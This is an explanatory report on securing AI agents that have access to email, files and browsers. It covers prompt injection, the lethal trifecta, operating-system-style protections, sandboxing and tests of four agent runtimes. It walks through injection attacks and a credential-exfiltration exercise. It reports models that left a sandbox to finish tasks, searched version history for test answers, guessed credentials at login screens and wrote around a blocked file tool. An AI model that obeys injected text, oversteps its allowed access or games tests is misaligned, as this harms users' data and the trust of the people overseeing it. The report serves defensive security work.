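# Security architecture for AI agents with access to files, email and browsers

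## What an agent runtime is and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model alone can only produce text, so it needs an agent runtime to open a mailbox, load a web page or change a file. The runtime is the software around the model that assembles its input, executes the actions it chooses and stores whatever has to last until the next session. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that fetches a page or sends an email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

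Agents became a distinct security problem when people began connecting them to real accounts. An agent with access to a user's mailbox, files and logged-in browser can do most of what the user could do at the keyboard, including things the user would never choose to do. The model that picks the actions makes mistakes, and outsiders can deceive it.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user writes to such an assistant: "Check the caterer's invoice against my order and save a note of any difference." The invoice is in the user's email. The order is on the caterer's website, where the user's browser is already logged in. The note belongs in a folder named Accounts.

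Pirch and colleagues summarize the runtime's work as a short loop. The runtime waits for an event, which may be a message, a notification from another service or a scheduled time. A component called the gateway checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime then gathers the agent's identity I (its name, manner and standing instructions), the relevant part of its long-term memory M, the descriptions of its tools T, the descriptions of its skills S and the session history C. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a kind of task. The runtime combines these inputs into the system prompt, p = f(I, M, T, S, C), and places the user's message after it. The model receives only the resulting list of messages.

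The model first outputs a request for a tool call to search the mailbox for the caterer's latest message. The runtime parses the request, runs the mail tool with the user's credentials, appends the text of the email to the list and passes the whole list back to the model. The second output is a request for the order page. The browser tool loads it under the user's login, and the runtime appends the page's text to the list too. The third output is a request to create a file in Accounts. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its step limit, and the user gets a reply.

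Much of agent security follows from two properties of this loop. First, the model never touches the mailbox or the disk directly. Every effect passes through the runtime, so the runtime, or something beneath it, can block it. Second, and less helpfully, the user's request, the caterer's email and the text of a web page all end up in the same list. Memory prolongs this mixing because runtimes condense long sessions into notes and reload them later, so a false or hostile sentence from one email can still affect the agent's behaviour weeks afterwards.

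### OpenClaw and other kinds of agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that first appeared in November 2025. Users install it on their own machine, give it access to a language model and to their accounts, and talk to it through messaging channels. It works across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web services, and it can extend itself by installing skills from a marketplace or modifying its own code. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. It also had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills.

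Other agents leave the user less to configure and fewer chances to make mistakes. A hosted agent runs on the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), when its model Claude executes code in the claude.ai chat product, the code runs in a container that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's own files. A coding agent such as Claude Code does run on the user's machine, with a shell and a file system, but it works mainly in a project folder, and its typical user can understand the commands it proposes. OpenClaw lacks the isolation of a provider's servers, and its user may not be an expert. Pirch and colleagues judge that agents of its type have the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface of any publicly available agents.

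An OpenClaw-style agent takes much of its direction from text files that contain its identity, preferences and safety guidance. The runtime copies these files into the system prompt. A line such as "never send files to strangers" is only part of the model's input, and later text can override it. Software therefore has to enforce such rules, and OpenClaw's record on that is mixed. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code (an environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach) but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a digest of a report in The Register. The security firm Trail of Bits then audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The developers fixed all those that required action, according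 to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In one recurring fault, what the software did could differ from what it had checked.

### Three sources of harm

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic groups agent risks by whether the harm starts with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users can cause harm through malice or carelessness. They may tell an agent to bypass a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they do not understand. The owner of the catering invoice might ask the assistant to "tidy up" the Accounts folder and lose a year of records.

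Model misbehaviour means harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company argues that better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid, so the risk does not simply shrink. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the developer's published report on the models' testing) describes a relevant test. Anthropic gave its models desktop tasks that stopped at a login screen, and supplied no password. An assistant whose login at the caterer's site has expired is in much the same position. Every production Claude model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every task. Anthropic had found that some of its training environments rewarded such guessing, and removed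 them from later training runs.

Outside attackers reach the agent through the material it reads, or attack the runtime and its network connections as they would any other software. These categories can overlap, as when an outside attacker works through a legitimate user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing anomalous to detect. The missing protections were a file boundary around the credentials and a block on outgoing traffic.

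### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Anthropic's system card gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user requests a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. Any message the mail tool returns, including the caterer's invoice, could contain such instructions, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

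Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, where data could be run as commands. When programs pasted a visitor's input into a database query, the database could treat part of that input as a command. Prepared statements prevent this by fixing the query's structure before the input arrives. Processors can also mark regions of memory as data that must never run as code. A language model has no such mechanism. It takes in one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the markers that label text as coming from the user are tokens in that same sequence. Training makes the model much more likely to respect the markers, but a cleverly worded email can still overcome that tendency.

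A strict separation would also make agents much less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likens prompt injection to dynamic code loading, where a program fetches new code while it runs, and points out that agents sometimes need this ability, since a tool's documentation is outside text that is supposed to change what the agent does. If the user says "do what the caterer asks about the deposit", the task is to follow the email, and a rule like "ignore instructions in emails" would prevent the agent from doing it.

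Specialists have been pessimistic about securing agents. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". The Decoder reported that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Pirch and colleagues account for this in their design by treating the model as a wholly untrusted component.

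### Measured attack rates

Models have nonetheless become far harder to fool. The security firm Gray Swan runs benchmarks in which attackers try to plant instructions that an agent will carry out. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's May 2026 account gives about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

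Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on a different Gray Swan benchmark, so its results are not comparable with the earlier ones. Attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher ones for those that came through tools and external content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

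Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attackers with greater advantages. In the coding and desktop control tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks from earlier work against Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards in the table are probes that check tool results for text resembling an injected instruction. In the browser test, a second classifier also reviewed the agent's actions.

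| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once (without; with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop control | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110; 0 of 110 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40; 36 of 40 |

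In the last row, all of the stronger attacker's successes came on requests that Anthropic's safety classifiers had routed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. This is reassuring about the model but less so about the product, because a user who selects Fable 5.1 is still exposed to attacks that work on Opus 4.8 whenever the older model answers instead.

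### Why a low rate is not a boundary

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1% and a thousand attempts, that chance is 63%. An attacker who doesn't care whose assistant is compromised can make a thousand attempts by sending one email to a thousand inboxes.

Real attack attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7% per attempt would imply 99% after a hundred attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Some scenarios evidently hold out while others fall early, so an average over scenarios is a poor guide to the weakest one, which is the one an attacker looks for. The average also depends on who is attacking. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card reported 4.8% for the same model, after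 the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Anthropic argues, with some justification, that its harshest tests are unrealistic. Real attackers seldom know the exact deployment they face, and repeated failures may expose them. Still, a security boundary gives a stronger guarantee than a low average success rate for attacks. If the operating system denies a program access to a folder, repeating the request doesn't help unless the code has a flaw, which can then be fixed. A low injection rate is useful because it means fewer incidents, but it is not enough to decide how much access an agent should have, because whoever grants the access must account for an attack that succeeds.

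### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An outsider who can get text in front of an agent with all three may be able to steal the private data. Removing any one of them prevents that theft, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

The catering assistant has all three. The mailbox and order history are private, the emails and web pages are untrusted, and the browser can send data out. Removing the tool that sends email would not help much, because the browser can also send data to a site's owner by submitting a form or by including the data in the address of a page it requests. Email is so hard to secure because the mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content.

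Willison's test is a quick way to spot a dangerous configuration, but it covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete the Accounts folder or pay a false invoice requires neither private data nor a way to send it out. For that reason, Gray Swan's benchmark counts destroyed data and unintended payments as successful attacks.

### Older principles of computer security

Every program and user should have only the access the job requires, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called least privilege in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975). Agents tend to break it by default because they inherit whatever credentials and network connections are in their environment. Goel (2026) calls this ambient authority in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a command shell,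 and ran each scenario ten times without protections. The agent used the shell in 40% of the runs in which reading and writing files would have been enough. It followed instructions planted in a project's files in 90% of the runs that tested this. Ten runs per scenario are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but none of the runs depended on a software flaw, since the agent already had the access it used.

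A reference monitor is a component that checks every access a program makes and that the program cannot bypass or alter. The term comes from a 1972 study that James Anderson led for the US Air Force. Saltzer and Schroeder made checking every access one of their principles, which they called complete mediation. Pirch and colleagues compare agent runtimes with operating systems and find that many OpenClaw-style agents lack a reference monitor, because the model's output, the tools, the memory and the file access are all in the same trust zone.

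Norm Hardy's 1988 paper "The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept its usage statistics. A user without that permission named the billing file in that directory as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. An assistant that forwards private mail because an incoming message requested it is a confused deputy too, though the sender can write any instruction in the email and is not limited to supplying a file name, as Hardy's user was.

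Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic treats risk as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the harm it could cause. It says that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while each new permission increases the potential damage. In the catering task, an assistant with access to the whole mailbox, every logged-in site and the full disk could ruin its owner. It needs only to read the caterer's messages, open the caterer's site and add files to Accounts to do the same job.

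## Which operating-system protections carry over

The designers of time-shared computers had to protect a machine from users who made mistakes, fell for tricks or meant harm. Pirch and colleagues argue that the developers of agents face much the same problem. They match each part of an agent to a part of an operating system, then check which classic protections would still work when a language model picks the actions.

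### The agent as an operating system

In this mapping, the model is an untrusted user. The runtime is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and decides what each program may do. Tools are system calls, the fixed requests through which a program asks the kernel to open a file or send data. Skills are programs, the model's context (the list of messages it receives) is working memory, and the agent's files are the disk. Scheduled jobs correspond to the scheduler, and the gateway corresponds to the network interface.

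Treating the model as the user means trusting it no more than an operating system trusts a user. An employee who believes a phishing email still cannot open a colleague's files, because the kernel checks permissions regardless of the employee's reasons. Pirch and colleagues want a runtime's limits to hold in the same way if the caterer's email misleads the model. Andrej Karpathy's earlier "LLM OS" analogy made the model the kernel. That may fairly describe how much the model coordinates, but it is poor security advice because everything else in an operating system relies on the kernel. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat the model and its context as the processor and the software around them as the operating system, and they also conclude that checks belong outside the model.

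The comparison with an operating system is inexact in several places. A human user has an account with its own permissions. The model usually has none and acts with the permissions of the person who installed it, so the runtime has no separate permissions to check. Li and colleagues describe this as running at "ring 0", the processor mode reserved for the kernel. That slightly overstates the agent's access, because the computer's kernel still limits it to what its owner may do, although on a personal computer this includes access to the owner's files, which are most of what is worth stealing.

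System calls are also narrower than tools. On a Unix-like system, nearly every attempt to read stored data passes through a single call, so a check there covers almost all reads. An agent may be able to read the same file with several tools, including a shell that runs arbitrary commands, and a malicious skill may replace a trusted tool with its own version. Pirch and colleagues recommend that the runtime fix the list of tools in advance, record where each one came from, check the arguments of every call and restrict which tools the model can use in a given context.

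Skills resemble programs even less. A program does what its code specifies, whereas a skill is mostly advice. The model reads the skill and then chooses tool calls, which can vary with the model, the task and the rest of the context. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) identifies predictability as the main difference, because an operating system schedules deterministic processes, while an agent may behave differently across two identical runs. A reviewer therefore learns less from one run of a skill than from one run of a program.

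### Protections that transfer directly

Sandboxing, network filtering and protected logs carry over almost unchanged, because they act on programs, connections and files and don't depend on what a text means. A sandbox that hides the tax folder hides it from a deceived model as well as from a faulty program. A filter that permits only listed destinations and a log that the agent can add to but not rewrite also work the same way in both cases.

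Operating-system protections work for agents only if they cover every route to the resource. In October 2026 Li and colleagues tested this on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls, so that the result depended only on the software. With approval prompts switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell could write there. When a real model was given the task, the file ended up outside the folder in all five runs. In four of them, the file tool had first blocked the write. Gemini CLI applied the rule only to its file tool, whereas an operating system would have applied it to the whole process.

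Agents can also borrow the idea of a small trusted core unchanged. Anderson's 1972 study required a reference monitor to be impossible to bypass or alter, and small enough for people to verify that it is correct. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's protections to hold. Microkernels keep this base small by moving inessential functions out of the kernel into less privileged processes. *AgenticOS* (2026) cites the microkernel seL4 as evidence that mathematically proving isolation and access control is feasible for a small code base. *Parallax* (2026) gives the example of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split it into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged process, so that an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still cannot perform the monitor's operations.

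The equivalent for an agent would be a small component that holds the credentials and carries out permitted actions, with the model, the skills and most of the tools outside it. Nanobot, a minimalist agent in the style of OpenClaw, comes close in size. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and most of the agent's functions are tools that use the same interface as third-party ones. But Pirch and colleagues point out that moving code out of the core improves security only if that code loses privileges and the core checks its requests.

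Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, a persistent problem in kernels written in C and C++. In an agent, these languages are most useful for code that parses untrusted input, loads skills or enforces policy. The core of IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw, is written in Rust. The gain from using Rust in an agent is probably smaller than in a kernel, because Python, which Nanobot is written in, already prevents most of these memory errors. Changing the language does not stop prompt injection or correct badly chosen permissions.

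### Permissions for skills

Phone operating systems make each app declare the permissions it needs and ask the user to approve them. An agent runtime could treat skills the same way and check the declared permissions at every tool call. For example, a weather skill should not be able to read private email, and a spreadsheet skill does not need an unrestricted shell.

Per-app permissions need adapting for agents because the runtime has to know on whose behalf a call is made. A phone can tell which app sent a request. In an agent, the instructions of two skills may sit in the same context, and the runtime can't reliably tell from the model's request which skill prompted it. Permissions for skills are therefore much easier to enforce if each skill runs in its own context. At the time of Pirch and colleagues' study, IronClaw had four broad permissions for sandboxed tools, and finer control was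 rare.

An administrator can also defeat least privilege by writing a policy that is too permissive, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes.

### Isolation between tools

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory. If a script runs three programs in a row, none of them can read the others' memory, and each receives only what the previous one passes on. So a program with access to secret files can pass on a total without revealing the files.

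Agents don't work this way. Let p be the system prompt, u the user's message, aₙ the model's nth action and rₙ the result that the tool returns. Then the model chooses its next action from everything so far:

aₙ = LLM(p, u, a₁, r₁, …, aₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁)

In the catering task, r₁ is the text of the caterer's email, which is an input to the choice of the order page, the wording of the note and every later action in the session. A hostile sentence in the email can lead the model to call the file-writing tool with arguments the attacker chose, without attacking the tool itself. A faulty tool can do the same kind of damage by returning nonsense. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of this sort in any of the four agents they studied, though some separation occurred by accident when a runtime condensed a long session.

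A separate context per tool would break the chain. *AgentSys* (2026) describes one design. Before the tool runs, the main agent declares the form of the answer it expects, which for the invoice might be a number, a date and a currency. The tool's raw output then goes to a short-lived worker, a second use of a model with a fresh context. The worker sees that output, the declared form and a compact record of the tool calls so far. It returns a structured object v₁, which software checks against the declaration, and the main agent's next action becomes

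a₂ = LLM(p, u, a₁, v₁)

The email can still mislead the worker into reporting a false total. But if v₁ holds only a number, a date and a currency, the email cannot pass an instruction to the main agent. The protection weakens as the fields allow freer text, since a field called "summary" can hold a sentence that may be an injection. It also gets in the way when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email.

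Some multi-agent frameworks already start each helper agent with a fresh context. In the set-up of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a specialist agent receives only a single string from the agent in charge. The framework's code prevents it from seeing the original request or the other specialists' results. This isolation keeps out bad influence, but it can also withhold the context a model would need to refuse a harmful task. The agent in charge tended to break harmful tasks into narrow pieces, so no specialist saw the overall purpose.

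Fresh contexts also add delay, because the model must process the new prompt before it can produce anything. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces this delay by preparing most of the helper's context in advance.

Giving a sub-agent a fresh context also does not reduce what it can do. Li and colleagues found that in all three coding agents, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, in 45 of 45 runs. They also found that text could still pass between contexts through the agent's memory files, and that deleting such a file did not remove the copy in the session transcript. Isolating tool calls therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved if every context can write to one shared memory.

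### Isolation between users

Several people may share one agent, for example in an office chat. Isolating them from one another would require a separate session history, memory and tool workspace for each person, and a runtime that uses the sender's verified identity to decide whose data to load. Instructing the model to keep one colleague's secrets from another does not enforce this isolation, because the model may fail to follow the instruction.

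OpenClaw's designers built it for a single owner. The United Nations University has warned organizations that the default session mode puts all conversations into one shared context, which exposes one person's history, files and access keys to another. Ordinary operating systems already offer a remedy for this problem, but not for the mixing of tool results. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a separate gateway for each group of people who trust one another, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

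### No counterpart to the code-data boundary

Researchers have tried to give language models an equivalent of the memory regions that a processor will not run as code, but Pirch and colleagues conclude that none of these attempts is yet reliable enough to serve as a boundary. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the operating system cannot provide that boundary instead. An instruction injected into a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls, and the agent may be permitted to make the file write that follows.

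Li and colleagues assessed common defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt and special markers around untrusted text met none of them. Training a model to rank instructions by their source partly met one requirement, that nothing can bypass the check. Pirch and colleagues advise developers to attach provenance labels to untrusted data and to have software outside the model check the resulting actions. This limits the consequences of a successful injection but does not prevent the injection itself.

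Li and colleagues also took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Eleven were present with essentially the same meaning, 26 were present but the model or another tool could get around them, 14 worked differently, and 65 were missing. Most of these judgements are based on documentation and design, but experiments on 25 of the mechanisms changed only two of the judgements. The findings are compatible with Pirch and colleagues' optimism, because current agents may lack protections that would be easy to transfer.

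The textbook list also revealed gaps that a catalogue of known attacks might miss. Ordinary programs cannot reset a computer's clock, but an agent receives the time as text. False dates in notes changed no decision in 30 runs because the models checked the system clock, but when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent allowed to act only after a certain date could therefore act too early.

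### A test of four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues tested how far existing agents have adopted these protections. They chose the project with the most GitHub stars in each of four groups: OpenClaw among general-purpose agents, IronClaw among security-focused ones, Nanobot among minimalist ones and NVIDIA's NemoClaw among wrappers. NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

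The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios. In 11, the attacker can message the agent, and in five, the attacker supplies a malicious skill. The attacker knows the source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean state before every test. To determine whether an attack succeeded, they used small eBPF monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel rather than the agent's own account. These programs watched the agent and every process it started for a specific sign of success, such as a write to a protected file.

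All four agents used qwen3.5-122b-a10b, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The researchers ran each scenario up to three times and counted it against the agent if the attacker reached the goal in any trial. They used recommended settings, so OpenClaw ran without a sandbox, which is its default, and Nanobot ran with one, as its documentation recommends.

| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
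|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between tools and users | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of web access and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All scenarios | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

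The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of the scenarios that applied to each agent. Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because of missing features or other constraints. IronClaw's count of seven is the joint lowest, partly because fewer scenarios applied to it.

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Every attack in the sandboxing group succeeded against OpenClaw, but only two of fifteen succeeded against IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot. Both resulted from small mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. Some of the gap is due more to settings than to design, since Nanobot's sandbox was on and OpenClaw's was off. Nanobot's result doesn't apply to users on Windows or macOS, where the tested version had no sandbox.

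NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a wrapper, so comparing the two is close to a controlled comparison. The wrapper stopped five of the sixteen attacks. Four of these aimed at the agent's code, configuration or secrets, and the fifth at arbitrary web access. The wrapper stopped none of the five attacks on isolation between tools and users, because a container limits the agent's access to outside resources and cannot separate conversations that the agent itself mixes.

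All four agents let one user obtain another's private data. All four also sent unsolicited messages to outside accounts on an attacker's behalf, even though they were designed mainly to reply to people who write to them. No protection was in place, so neither result required a subtle exploit.

The choice of model mattered more for OpenClaw than the headline result suggests. When the researchers repeated the sixteen scenarios with GPT-5.5, five attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, none of them in the sandboxing group. Six succeeded against IronClaw, one fewer than before. The figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers adapted some prompts for IronClaw but left OpenClaw's largely unchanged to save money. The sandboxing attacks on OpenClaw failed because the model did not carry them out, and OpenClaw's software would not have blocked them. In one IronClaw scenario, GPT-5.5 looked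 up another user's secret as requested but returned it partly redacted.

The results have other limits. An expert could configure these agents more strictly, although Pirch and colleagues reasonably reply that ordinary users should not have to. Each agent used only one messaging channel, Telegram for NemoClaw and Matrix for the rest. The researchers chose 16 direct attacks and left out longer attack chains, so an agent that withstood all 16 would not necessarily be secure. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The software also dates from spring 2026, and all four projects change quickly.

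### Changes since the study

Pirch and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four agents. None of the projects seems to have responded publicly to the study, but all four have released new versions.

OpenClaw attributes leaks between users to unsupported use. Its documentation lists reports that assume hostile users on one gateway as "not vulnerabilities by design", along with prompt injections that bypass no access rule or sandbox. By default, an unsandboxed agent can read every session on its gateway, including other people's. Version 2.0 added shared sessions, but the developers say the sharing controls are not a security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. OpenClaw's position is defensible for one person's assistant, but it leaves an office with a shared agent unprotected. The sandboxing results still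 matter for a single user, because an instruction hidden in the owner's email could target the same files as a hostile colleague's message. Some of the new features are relevant to those results. According to TechSpot, version 2.0 can restrict file access to a workspace and keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and the model's context.

IronClaw has changed the most. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.23.0* (2026) announced "complete multi-tenant isolation", but in the next version, which Pirch and colleagues tested, one user could still obtain another's data in the default configuration. The developers then rebuilt the agent. NEAR AI's *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026) describes a design that separates deciding on actions from carrying them out and sends every action through a single checkpoint, like a reference monitor. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026) gave each user a persistent sandbox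 container and an outgoing-traffic filter, and kept secrets away from the code in the sandbox. These changes address the right weaknesses, but the only evidence for them so far is the developers' own description.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, NemoClaw was still an early preview at version 0.0.135, more than a hundred releases after the one tested. Versions 0.0.131 to 0.0.135 mainly improved credential handling, recovery after failures and diagnostics, and did not introduce separate contexts for tools or users.

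Nanobot version 0.3.0 fixed three low-severity flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19243* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a fault in the agent's filter on shell commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19244* (2026) describes connectors that could offer the model functions that were not permitted. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19245* (2026) describes environment variables, where programs often keep secrets, that could leak back into the agent's commands. Nanobot had blocked Pirch and colleagues' attempt to read such variables, but passing their scenario did not mean that the variables were safe.

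Newer measurements suggest the overall pattern persists. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test from October, reports average attack success rates of 65.7% and 69.2% for OpenClaw on its two sets of tests, and 56.2% and 50.9% for NemoClaw, with one model missing from the NemoClaw average. SeClaw, a stricter runtime, held the rates to 13.0% and 10.5%, but it scored 52.8% for completing the user's tasks in the first set, against 78.5% for OpenClaw. NEAR AI maintains that its checkpoint does not reduce task completion, and reports that IronClaw 1.0 leads three benchmarks of usefulness, none of which measures security.

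## Isolating the code an agent runs and the files it touches

In Pirch and colleagues' tests, sandboxing made the clearest difference between agents. A sandbox can be a list of rules that the computer's kernel applies to one program, or a complete second computer in software. The location of the sandbox's boundary matters most, because it determines which code has to fail before an attacker can reach the user's files.

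### Kinds of isolation

A process sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the user's operating system, and the kernel applies extra rules to them. On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, which has been part of the system since 2007. A Seatbelt policy is a short text. The example in AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk on OpenAI's Codex starts by denying everything, so further rules have to allow the file and process operations that the work needs.

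Linux has several isolation mechanisms, and products combine them. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system, and the program cannot open folders missing from that view. Landlock restricts a program to listed paths, and newer versions can also restrict network ports. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block a whole function such as opening a network connection. In November 2025, Codex combined Landlock for files with seccomp for the network, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). By June 2026, Codex was using bubblewrap on Linux, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*.

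Containers add a private file system and limits on memory and processor time. They still use the kernel of the host, the computer they run on (Sekaran and Selajev, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*).

Google's gVisor places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program. According to Docker, it intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, network and memory functions. For operations that require the host, such as reading a disk, the Sentry makes a restricted and heavily filtered call.

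A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program called the virtual machine monitor supplies simulated disks and network cards. MicroVMs work the same way but use a stripped-down guest that starts quickly.

WebAssembly is an instruction format for code that runs inside another program, the WebAssembly runtime. The runtime gives the code a private block of memory and only the functions the developer supplies. Coding agents need a shell and ordinary Linux tools, so WebAssembly does not suit them well. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, works around this with a PC emulator compiled to WebAssembly. The emulator starts a small Linux system in which the agent's commands run.

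| Isolation | What enforces it | What a flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | The host's kernel | The whole computer, if the permitted system calls can reach the flaw |
| gVisor | The Sentry and a filter on its system calls | The Sentry's own process; the rest of the computer takes a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor | For a flaw in the guest kernel, the virtual machine and its shared folders; the host takes a further flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the host's kernel |
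| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime | Whatever that runtime's process can reach; the code inside cannot call the host's kernel directly |

The differences in the table matter when someone attacks the isolation itself. If the catering assistant misreads a request and tries to delete a folder outside the permitted paths, a process sandbox stops it as well as a virtual machine does.

### Exposure of the host's kernel

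Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host's kernel five sandbox products expose. They installed each one with its default settings on the same Linux server and ran two small workloads a hundred times each. The light workload printed a line of text, and the heavy one loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. They counted how many different system calls the isolating software made to the host. They also checked whether a program in the sandbox could reach each of 14 kernel functions and devices that past exploits had relied on.

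| Product | Isolation | Different system calls to the host (light; heavy) | Risky functions reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 5; 8 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13; 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 22; 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33; 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 57; 62 | 11 |

The system-call counts follow the expected order, with microVMs lowest and the container highest, but the last column does not. Arrakis does worst there, partly because its guests could reach the Linux interface for running further virtual machines. However, a reachable function is not necessarily exploitable. Daytona and Microsandbox both have a count of 11, but Daytona's is probably worse because its code runs directly on the host's kernel, so any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger applies there too. Microsandbox has a guest kernel between the code and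 the host's kernel.

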